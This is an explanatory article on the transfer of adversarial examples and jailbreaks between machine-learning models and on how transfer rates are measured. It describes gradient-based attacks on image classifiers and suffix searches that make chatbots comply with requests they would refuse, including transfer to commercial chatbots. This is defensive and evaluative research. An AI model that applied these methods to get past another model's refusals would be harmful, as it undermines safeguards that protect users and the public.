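# Transfer of adversarial examples and jailbreaks as a measure of shared vulnerability

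## What it means for an attack to transfer

An attack on a machine-learning model transfers when an input built to break that model also breaks another. Researchers reported this effect in 2013 with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and again ten years later with chatbots. Transfer is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that such systems remain vulnerable, and their examples include stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

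Attackers care about transfer because it lets them develop an attack on a model they own and then use it against someone else's. Other people have started to treat transfer as a measurement, reasoning that if the same input breaks two models, the models may share a flaw.

### An image and a request

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. They shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the new one a gibbon with high confidence.

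The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. If f is the classifier and x the original picture, the attacker looks for a small change r such that f(x + r) differs from f(x). *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists the usual ways of measuring "small", including the largest change to any single pixel and the Euclidean length of r. The definition needs such a limit because otherwise anyone could change the classifier's answer by replacing the panda with a picture of a gibbon.

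Choosing the change on purpose matters as much as keeping it slight. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that a network still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable to a person. It got none right when the changes were roughly a sixteenth as large but chosen against that network.

Attacks on language models look different on the surface. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or other input that makes the model comply anyway. Many jailbreaks are stories or role-plays that people wrote by hand. Others come from a search algorithm that adds a string of text to the end of the user's request and leaves the request itself unchanged.

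A jailbreak need not be small or hard to notice. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, such as "panda", but someone has to read a chatbot's reply and decide whether it really complied. Success is therefore less clearly defined for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers, which makes any count of successful jailbreaks less clear-cut too.

### Loss, gradients and access

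Most automated attacks use the same basic method as training. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, usually to raise the loss.

The input gradient shows which way to adjust it. For every number in the input, it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

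r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ J the input gradient. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever way increases the loss.

Such a small step can have a large effect because many tiny changes add up. This is easiest to see in a model that just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m, the step shifts the total by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01 (an invented figure), the change to each number shifts the total by only 0.00007 on average, but together the changes shift it by more than 10. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its changes mostly cancel.

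Text is harder for an attacker to work with because a word cannot be changed by 0.7%. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement pieces of text, which the algorithm then tries out. The attack also lowers the loss instead of raising it, because the loss here measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing.

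An attacker who has a model's weights, and can therefore compute gradients, has white-box access. One who doesn't has black-box access, typically to a commercial service that accepts inputs and returns outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack black-box when the attacker can observe only the target's outputs. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls that gray-box and reserves "black-box" for attackers who learn nothing from the target. The difference matters because an attack built by querying the target already reflects some information about it.

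In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box access to a source model (many papers call it the surrogate) to build an input, then tries the finished input on a target model. The transfer rate is the share of attacks that succeed on the source that also succeed on the target.

### Many requests or many models

A universal attack works on many inputs or requests, whereas a transferable attack works on many models. The two properties are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same paper and sometimes in the same attack.

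Transfer across models is different from universality across inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the change to their panda picture from the gradient for that one photograph. If the altered picture fools a second classifier, the attack has transferred, whether or not the same change would affect a photograph of a bus. A single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel nearly every photograph is universal, even if it has no effect on any other classifier. Similarly, a string that gets one chatbot to comply with a hundred forbidden requests is universal, but it has transferred only if it also works on another chatbot.

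Some attacks work across both inputs and models. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes patterns that work across photographs. It reports that the pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, changed the answers of every other architecture in the comparison on more than 53% of images. The paper calls such patterns "doubly-universal", which is apt but blurs the distinction between universality and transfer. Zou and colleagues deliberately sought both properties by searching for one string that worked on many requests and on several models at once.

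Only the second property, transfer, is direct evidence that models share a weakness. A universal attack shows that one model fails in the same way across many requests, but not whether other models fail that way too.

### From handwritten digits to chatbots

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". Their method searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong category, and it found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, the changes made a network classify a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches.

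The researchers had expected the details of each change to be specific to the network it was built against. They split a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits into halves, trained networks on each half separately, and fed the adversarial examples for one network to the others. A network trained on one half misclassified 100% of the examples built against it. A second network, with the same design but trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of them, a low rate but more than the 2.4% it got wrong under random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the larger size still caused under 3%.

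Adversarial examples transferred between networks in the earliest experiments, but the transfer rate depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that networks have "intrinsic blind spots" connected to the data in a non-obvious way. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much like the rational numbers among the reals.

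Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed with that guess, because it didn't explain why two networks would have their tiny, scattered pockets of adversarial examples in the same places. They argued that networks behave much more like the simple weighted sum above than people had assumed. The direction of the change is then what matters, and a broad region of changes will work as long as they point roughly along the gradient. Two networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that hurts one tends to hurt the other.

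The paper also tested this explanation by building adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models, a linear model and a highly non-linear radial basis function network. On examples that both the deep network and the simpler model got wrong, the linear model gave the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time and the non-linear one 54.3%. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, and the paper concedes that the hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that transfer.

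*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near each picture. This seems to undermine exact linearity more than approximate linearity, since many pieces with similar slopes would still make the network nearly linear. Zhang and colleagues call the cause of adversarial examples an open question and note that the attack derived from the linear theory is still widely used.

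Transfer became a practical means of attack in 2016. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked an image classifier that a company called MetaMind hosted online. They could only send it images and read the labels it returned. They collected labels for a small set of images and trained their own network on them. They then generated new images by shifting the existing ones in directions that changed their network's output, had MetaMind label those, and retrained, repeating the process several times. Finally, they built adversarial examples on this substitute network, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

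This is strong evidence that keeping a model's weights secret offers little protection. It is weaker evidence that models in general share weaknesses. The attackers trained the substitute on the target's answers, and the two models' gradients were correlated, according to an appendix, so the attackers had created some of the similarity that let the attack transfer.

A second paper from the same year avoids this problem in its opening experiments. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five different kinds of model on the same handwritten digits, none of them on another's output, and tested each on the adversarial examples built against the others. The models shared vulnerabilities very unevenly. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples built against logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier), and a decision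 tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on which kind of model the examples came from, though the changes made to the digits were about a tenth as large in the examples built against decision trees as in the others.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text optimised on small open models could also jailbreak commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. They suspected that the attack worked on ChatGPT partly because the training data of one source model, Vicuna, included ChatGPT's outputs. This is the same problem as in the MetaMind attack, although nobody had built Vicuna to be a substitute for ChatGPT.

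### Three claims in one inference

By 2025, researchers were explicitly treating transfer as a measure of shared vulnerability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest to break AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as web access. After the contest, the organisers tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. They wrote that the high transfer they found "suggests underlying shared vulnerabilities" and with them "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems".

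The inference is that if attacks transfer between models, the models share a weakness and so may fail together. Suppose a bank buys models from two companies and pays a claim only when both models approve it. The bank wants to know whether the second model adds any protection. "Share a weakness" could mean at least three things, and the bank would need different evidence for each.

One meaning is that the same exploit works on both models, which we will call exploit transfer. For example, a fraudster finds a document that fools the first model, submits it unchanged to the second, and fools that one too. A transfer rate measures exploit transfer as long as the input is unchanged, but in contests it can change. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), on a later competition, warns that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which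 may make transfer look higher than it is.

Adapted attacks are evidence for a different claim, that the same method works on both models when someone runs it afresh on each. This is shared method susceptibility, and it can hold where exploit transfer nearly fails. The 2013 digits already show it: the search procedure of Szegedy and colleagues defeated both twins completely, while the finished examples for one twin, at their smallest, fooled the other 5.9% of the time. A bank with those two classifiers would be fairly safe from a copied attack and wide open to a fraudster prepared to do the work twice. (How safe depends on whether one input could be built to fool both at once, which neither figure settles.)

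A finished exploit can also transfer to a model on which the method that produced it works poorly. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker, so a gradient-based method fails when run directly on the defended model. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitute attack could get past defences that had made adversarial examples harder to build, because the substitute model had no such defence.

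The last meaning involves no attacker. The two models may err on the same ordinary inputs, such as a smudged form or an unusual but honest claim. Researchers measure this as error consistency, which is how much more often two models are right and wrong on the same inputs than would be expected from their accuracies alone. This meaning matters most to a bank that worries mainly about everyday mistakes, but it is also the furthest from what a transfer rate measures. If adversarial examples are as rare in natural data as Szegedy and colleagues supposed, two models could share many of them and still make their daily mistakes on different forms. Models could also fail on the same forms because the forms are illegible, without sharing any exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar functions, which gives some reason to expect the two kinds of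 failure to occur together. But their experiments compared answers on adversarial examples and did not show how much the models' mistakes on unmodified digits overlapped.

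## How a transfer rate is measured

To measure transfer from model A to model B, a researcher chooses a set of ordinary inputs and builds an attack on A from each one. The researcher keeps the attacks that work, runs them unchanged on B, decides which of B's outputs count as failures, and divides:

transfer rate from A to B = (attacks that break both A and B) / (attacks that break A)

If 80 of 100 attacks break model A and 20 of those 80 also break model B, the transfer rate from A to B is 25%. Repeating this measurement for every ordered pair in a group of models produces a transfer matrix, a table with source models as rows and target models as columns. The rate from A to B and the rate from B to A are separate entries.

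Papers differ at all of these steps, including the division. Some divide by all attempted attacks, which would make the rate in this example 20%, or slightly more if a few attacks fail on A but break B. The choice hardly matters for image classifiers, because a good white-box attack breaks its source nearly every time. It matters a lot for jailbreaks, which often fail on the source, and keeping only those that succeed there can leave a small sample. If 30 jailbreaks work on A and 10 of them work on B, the rate is 33%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 19% to 51%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work warning that small evaluations of language models give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

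### Which inputs to count

If B already gets 20% of the original pictures wrong, it will probably get most of the altered versions of those pictures wrong too, so nearly a fifth of the attacks would seem to transfer even if they had no effect on B. Researchers usually avoid this by using only inputs that both models get right. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) used only images that all seven of their classifiers got right. This left 19,025 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or about 38% of the set they started from.

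This filter removes errors that existed before the attack, but it keeps images that a model only narrowly gets right. Ozbulak and colleagues also added random noise to the images, or changed the contrast, within the limit they had set for the attacks. About half of the images then changed label on at least one of the seven models. The limit was generous, at 38 steps per pixel on a scale of 255, and the share for any single model is presumably smaller. But some of the "transfer" at that limit would have happened without any attack on a source model. Testing the target with noise of the same size and subtracting the noise's success rate gives a better estimate of how much the attack itself transferred.

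For a chatbot, the equivalent of a correctly labelled picture is a request that the model refuses when no jailbreak is used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Even with no jailbreak, the requests "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. One reason is that many of them weren't harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

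If the test includes requests that both models answer without a jailbreak, they will look like successful jailbreaks on the source and successful transfers to the target. A careful researcher would first send the plain requests to both models and drop any that either model answers, or at least report the no-attack rate next to the transfer rate.

### How far the attack pushes

A transfer rate means very little without the limit on how much the picture was changed, because a larger change is more likely to fool a second model. Experiments on handwritten digits showed this in 2013, and the effect is just as steep for larger networks. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), one set of transferred attacks on the classifier VGG16 succeeded 11.2% of the time at the smallest of three limits, 28.7% at the middle one and 61.7% at the largest.

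Two attacks with the same limit can also differ in how much of it they use. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps along the input gradient and pulls the picture back whenever the change exceeds the limit. It usually keeps going after the source has given a wrong answer, so the finished picture is often well past the point where the source first failed. Other attacks look for the smallest change that works, so their pictures barely fool the source, and there is less reason to expect them to fool other models.

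### How many tries, and who judges them

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can fail once and work the next time. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this matters with a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and the suffix search of Zou and colleagues scored 31%. But the first method got 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the suffix search got a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

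Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's output very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with around 50 tries and a somewhat different judge, and the best method scored 88%.

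The problem gets worse with transfer because there are two models to sample. Suppose a jailbreak has a 2% chance of working on each try, on both model A and model B. In 50 tries on A, it has a 64% chance of working at least once, so it will often count as a successful attack. In one try on B, it has only a 2% chance. The researcher would report almost no transfer, even though the two models respond to the attack identically. The researcher can catch this by rerunning A's successful attacks on A, with as many tries as B gets. If they work again only 2% of the time, there is no reason to expect a higher rate on B.

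Image experiments can also give the attacker extra tries. Ozbulak and colleagues ran their attacks for up to 50 steps, tested the picture on the other six models at each step, and saved the smallest change that fooled them. Their rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows when to stop, which requires access to the target.

The researcher also has to decide whether the target failed. With image classifiers, they can count any wrong answer or only the same wrong answer that the source gave. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) built adversarial examples on one network and tried them on 100 others that had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting weights. The examples changed a target's answer 36% of the time on average, and changed it to the source's wrong answer 23% of the time. An attacker who just wants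 a mistake cares about the first figure, but the second seems like better evidence of a common flaw, since two models can fail on a damaged picture for different reasons.

For jailbreaks the judge is usually another program, often a language model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average

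TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models appear different. In their example, the true success rate is 50% for both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But on one model it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, while on the other these figures are 76% and 16% (both pairs follow from the numbers they give). The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook an older model's way of responding safely for compliance, an error the judges rarely made on models other than this one, Claude 2.1.

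The judge's errors on the source model also affect the transfer rate. Suppose 20 of 100 jailbreaks work on A, and the judge catches all of them but also passes 8 of the failures. If half of the 20 work on B and none of the 8 do, the measured transfer rate is 10 in 28, or 36%, instead of 50%. Errors can also raise the rate. Judges sometimes mistake hallucinated replies for compliance, and nonsense suffixes may make such replies more common. A suffix that makes both A and B hallucinate could then count as a transfer even though neither model complied.

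### Correcting for a weak target

Even a carefully measured transfer rate depends both on whether A and B have something in common and on how easy B is to break. Suppose that attacks from all sources succeed, on average, 60% of the time against target B and 5% of the time against target C. Attacks built on A succeed 60% of the time against B, which is only average, and 15% of the time against C, which is three times the average.

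| Attacks built on | Break B | Break C |
|---|---|---|
| A typical source | 60% | 5% |
| A | 60% | 15% |
| A relative to a typical source | 1 times | 3 times |

A's attacks work three times as often as usual against C, but against B they do no better than attacks from other sources. Only C therefore shows a link with A, even though A's raw transfer rate to B is much higher. The results for B also help rule out the possibility that A simply produces unusually strong attacks, because those would probably have done better than average against B too.

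Katzir and Elovici appear to have found a case of this. They built adversarial examples on a network that reads handwritten digits, then tried them on 100 networks that differed from the source only in their random starting weights and on 100 random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. On average, the examples fooled the near-identical networks 8% of the time and the random forests 74% of the time. The difference is much more likely to come from random forests being easy to fool with changes of this kind than from the source being more similar to them. Checking this would require attacks from other sources.

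The correction has drawbacks. The ratio is unstable when the baseline is low. With 40 attacks, a rate of 15% against a baseline of 5% gives a ratio of 3, but that is only six successes against two. The ratio also has a ceiling. When the baseline is 60%, it can't exceed 1.67, because no attack set can succeed more than 100% of the time. More importantly, the correction removes any weakness that all the sources share with B. If every model in the matrix had the same flaw, attacks from every source would break B, B would have a high baseline, and the flaw would look like B's own problem. The corrected figure therefore shows what is specific to the pair A and B, and the raw figure is still better for some purposes. The bank that pays a claim only when two models approve it should care that 60% of the attacks that get past A also get past B, whatever the reason.

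Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, correct for weak targets in another way. They object that success rates flatter robust source models, meaning ones that take a large change to fool. Attacks on a robust source have to be strong, and a strong attack will break a weak target even if it points in a poor direction. They therefore look at how large a change each attack needs before the target gives a wrong answer, and compare it with two other attacks on the same target:

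T = (D_black − D_transfer) / (D_black − D_white)

Here D is the average size of the change, measured separately for a black-box attack that queries the target, the transferred attack, and a white-box attack that uses the target's weights. A score of 1 means the transferred attack is as efficient as the white-box attack, and 0 means it is no better than the black-box attack. The score can be negative.

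Maho and colleagues filled in a matrix of 48 sources by 48 targets, using 100 images that all the models got right. Negative scores were more common than positive ones. With the best of their three transfer attacks, an attacker who chose a source at random, excluding close relatives of the target, scored −0.16 on average, while one who knew the best source scored 0.52. These rules were generous to the attacker, because the researchers assumed the attacker could find the smallest change along each transferred attack's direction that fooled the target.

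The matrix also shows that one small transformer (a design that compares all parts of the picture with one another) was a good source against almost every target, while DPN68b was always a bad source. A network trained on adversarial examples was a very hard target. Adversarial examples usually transferred well between related designs, but there were exceptions. For example, EfficientNet-B0 was a better source against the large version of MixNet than the medium MixNet was.

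### Why the two directions differ

The transfer rate from model A to model B is often quite different from the rate from B to A. Some researchers therefore doubt that transfer comes from similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of inputs where a model's answer changes. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so if similarity caused transfer, the two rates would probably be close.

The transfer rate between two models can depend on which one the attack is built on. Suppose an attack changes a picture along a single direction, and model A changes its answer after 2 units and model B after 5. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past 2 when built on A, which doesn't fool B. When built on B, it stops just past 5, which also fools A. Transfer is 100% from B to A and zero from A to B, although the gap between the two boundaries is the same in both cases. If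 the attack instead always changes the picture by 8 units, it transfers both ways and the asymmetry disappears.

In practice the source affects both the direction and the size of the change, and some models make better sources or targets than others. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested 20 convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it, under 14 attack settings. AlexNet, an old, simple network, was the best source in 8 settings and the hardest target in 8. RegNet_X_32GF, a much larger network, was the easiest target in all 14 and the worst source in 8.

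Averaging the transfer rates in the two directions hides any difference between them. A pair with rates of 60% and 10% gets the same average, 35%, as a pair with 35% each way. That may be acceptable for describing how alike two models are, but an attacker who has model A and wants to break model B needs only the A-to-B rate. The average also doesn't correct for weak targets, so two models that are both easy to break will tend to look similar.

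### One similarity score for 69 classifiers

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, made this average into a measure of how similar two models are. They call it Similarity by Attack Transferability, or SAT:

SAT(A, B) = log max{ ε, 100 · (1 / 2N) · Σ [ 1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

The sum runs over the N inputs that both models classify correctly. For each input, y is the correct label, x_A is the version built to fool A, and x_B is the version built to fool B. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula averages how often each model is fooled by examples built for the other and expresses the result as a percentage. The small number ε keeps the logarithm defined when no attack transfers. If every attack transfers both ways, SAT is log 100, or about 4.6. SAT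 divides by all attempts, which is reasonable here because the attack nearly always fools the model it was built for.

Hwang and colleagues computed SAT for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose models with accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that a large gap in accuracy wouldn't distort the comparison, and left out models trained in unusual ways, such as on extra data. They attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD on 5,000 images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

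They then described each model by 13 design choices and fitted a statistical model that predicted SAT from differences in those choices. The basic type of network, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most. The first layer, which takes in the raw image, mattered about as much as standard components such as the activation function. A popular method for reducing the computation in convolutions made little difference.

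The researchers also used SAT to sort the models into ten groups, a number they chose themselves. One group consists almost entirely of ResNets, a classic family of convolutional networks, and their close relatives. Another contains mostly transformers that cut the picture into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, but also ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that cuts the picture up in the same way. This fits the finding about the first layer, but it is hard to be sure which component explains the grouping, because certain components tend to be used together. ConvNeXt-T also shares its activation function and normalisation method with the transformers in its group.

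In a second comparison, which is easier to interpret, Hwang and colleagues measured SAT between copies of one design, ResNet-50, trained in different ways. Copies that differed only in their random starting weights had an average SAT of 4.23, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 69%. Copies trained with different methods, such as other ways of altering the training pictures, averaged 3.27, or about 26%. The average over all 69 designs was 2.73, or about 15%. A transformer called ViT-S gave similar results. So at similar accuracy, changing the design reduced transfer more than retraining the same design did.

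These percentages depend on the attack. Katzir and Elovici's networks also differed only in their starting weights, but the average transfer rate was 36% for photographs and 8% for digits. Much of the difference from the percentages above probably comes from their attack, which stays very close to the source model's decision boundary, though the data and network designs also differed. The ranking of model pairs seems to depend less on the attack than the percentages do. When Hwang and colleagues replaced PGD with a stronger attack, AutoAttack, on eight of their models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. They also report that SAT is higher for pairs that misclassify the same images.

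Klause and Bunzel measured the similarity of their 20 networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations inside two networks as they process the same pictures. They found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer rate. This doesn't contradict the 69-model study, because two networks can have similar activations and different outputs, or the reverse. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish representational similarity, which concerns a network's internal activations, from functional similarity, which concerns its outputs. CKA measures the first and SAT the second.

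The 2025 study also had less chance of finding a relationship, because nearly all the CKA scores were close to 0.45 and, for most attacks, the transfer rates hardly varied between networks. A decision tree predicted the rates of some targeted attacks (black-box attacks and one family of white-box attacks) to within one percentage point more than 90% of the time. But its inputs also included the number of layers in each network, so it may have learned which targets were weak without relying much on similarity. For all non-targeted attacks together, the tree's predictions were worse than guessing the average.

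There is also some reason to doubt the absolute rates. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time after transfer but only about 87% of the time on the networks they came from, and Klause and Bunzel don't explain why attacks would work better after transfer. Targeted PGD also transferred more often than non-targeted PGD (75% against 46%), whereas Katzir and Elovici found that targeted transfer was rarer. The two studies may use different definitions of "targeted" success.

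### The choice of test points

Katzir and Elovici argue that a transfer rate depends on the test inputs as much as on the pair of models. An adversarial example fools the source model because the original picture and the altered one lie on opposite sides of one of the source's decision boundaries. It fools the target model only if the two pictures also lie on opposite sides of one of the target's boundaries. Knowing where the target's boundaries run near one picture is little help in predicting where they run near another, so the same two models can have very different transfer rates on different test sets.

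Their experiments support the first part of this, since whether an attack transferred depended heavily on the image it started from. For the digits, they built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and recorded what share of the 100 sibling networks each example fooled. The standard deviation of that share averaged 0.02 among examples from the same image, compared with 0.18 across all examples. For photographs, the figures were 0.19 and 0.45.

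A hundred adversarial examples from a single image therefore count as far fewer than 100 independent tests, so the number of separate images matters more than the number of attacks.

Ozbulak and colleagues show that the choice of source images can distort a whole transfer matrix. They split their images into two halves, according to whether plain noise could change at least one model's prediction, and made a separate matrix for each half. The transfer rates were very different, even though the models and the attack were the same. They also found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5% even with 1,000 images drawn at random from the full set.

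That is an extreme case, and typical sampling error seems to be much smaller. For one pair of models, Hwang and colleagues drew ten random sets of images and compared the transfer rates. The standard deviation of the rates was 1.88 percentage points with 500 images and 0.77 with 5,000. Using more images reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make a rate measured on one kind of image apply to another kind.

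The source's random starting weights matter too. When Katzir and Elovici repeated the photograph experiment with a second source that differed only in those weights, the two sources agreed in 80% of cases on whether an attack would transfer. But much of that agreement came from attacks that fooled no target, and without them it dropped to 27%.

They conclude from this that transfer is less of a threat than people think, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given attack will work. Their example is a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too risky. That seems right for an attacker who has one chance and a lot to lose. But a fraudster who can send a bank thousands of forged documents doesn't need to know which will work, so the average rate is still the relevant number, as long as the researchers measured it on similar documents.

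## How aligned gradients carry an attack from one model to another

Attacks can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the other direction, and both transfer rates rise as the attacker makes larger changes to the input. A short calculation with input gradients explains much of this. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives it by treating a model's loss as linear near the original input, then tests it on handwritten digits, Android apps and photographs of faces.

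### The first-order calculation

Let g_S be the source model's input gradient at the original picture and g_T the target's. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the picture, the target's loss rises by about

δ · g_T

This multiplies the change to each pixel by the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel and adds up the results. It is a first-order approximation because it assumes the gradient stays constant as the picture changes.

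The attacker doesn't know g_T, so they choose the change that works best on the source. If the limit ε applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the best choice is a step of length ε along the source's gradient:

δ = ε · g_S / ‖g_S‖

where ‖g_S‖ is the length of the gradient. Adding this step to the picture raises the target's loss by about

ε · (g_S · g_T) / ‖g_S‖ = ε · ‖g_T‖ · R, where R = (g_S · g_T) / (‖g_S‖ · ‖g_T‖)

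R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, the attack on the source makes the target's answer harder to change.

An attacker with the target's weights would step along g_T, so R would be 1 and the loss would rise by ε · ‖g_T‖. R is therefore the transferred attack's effect as a fraction of this white-box attack's effect. If the target's gradient has length 3 and the limit ε is 0.5, a white-box attack raises the loss by 1.5, and a transferred attack with an alignment of 0.2 raises it by 0.3. If the limit applies to each pixel, the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient and the definition of alignment changes slightly, but the reasoning is the same.

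The length of the source's gradient cancels out, but the target's does not. So although the alignment is the same in both directions, if one model has much larger gradients than the other, attacks will transfer to it more easily than from it. This weakens the argument that similarity can't explain transfer, which relies on transfer rates differing by direction.

Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variability of the source's loss:

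V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the source's loss at a point, and the averages run over copies of the source trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot between copies, an attack on one copy probably exploits a quirk of its training set. V isn't a factor in the formula above, but it affects how well the source's gradient is likely to match another model's and whether an attack with many steps ends at an input that also fools the target.

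None of this explains why separately trained models should have aligned gradients. However, *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) proves results about shared adversarial directions for linear classifiers and small two-layer networks.

### Eights, nines and malware

In their main digit experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier, from linear ones to small neural networks, to tell eights from nines. Each kind had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training, which usually gives a smoother model with smaller gradients. The source and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker never queried a target. Adding random forests brought the number of targets to twelve.

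The two versions of the linear support vector machine, which separates the digits with a flat boundary, show all three quantities at work.

| Linear support vector machine | Error under white-box attack (ε = 1) | Alignment with a copy trained on other digits | Average error caused in the twelve targets (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularised | 96% | 0.14 | 22% |
| Strongly regularised | 19% | 0.88 | 69% |

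The weakly regularised version was easy to break, but attacks built on it transferred poorly to other models. Its gradient depended so much on the particular digits it was trained on that it barely aligned with the gradient of the same model trained on other digits. Attacks built on the strongly regularised version transferred much better, although that version was harder to break. In all five kinds of classifier, attacks from the more strongly regularised version transferred better on average.

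Attacks between these two versions also transferred much better in one direction. At ε = 2, attacks built on the smooth version raised the rough version's error rate to 80%, while attacks built on the rough version raised the smooth version's to only 11%. The alignment was almost the same in both directions (0.32 and 0.35, differing slightly because models in the two roles had different training digits), so most of the gap presumably comes from the rough version's larger gradients. Comparing gradient sizes only works within one kind of classifier, though, since weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but wasn't the most vulnerable model.

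Across all pairs of models with gradients, alignment had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the changes an attacker would build on the source and on the target. This is weaker evidence than it seems because six of the ten models were linear. For a linear model, the best change points along the gradient, so the two measurements are nearly the same.

The better test compares alignment with the damage a transferred attack does. Demontis and colleagues divided each target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack, and this ratio correlated with alignment at 0.91. The correlation was 0.69 for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, where the attacker could only add features. So alignment predicts much of an attack's relative success, though the 100 pairs of models in each experiment came from only ten designs.

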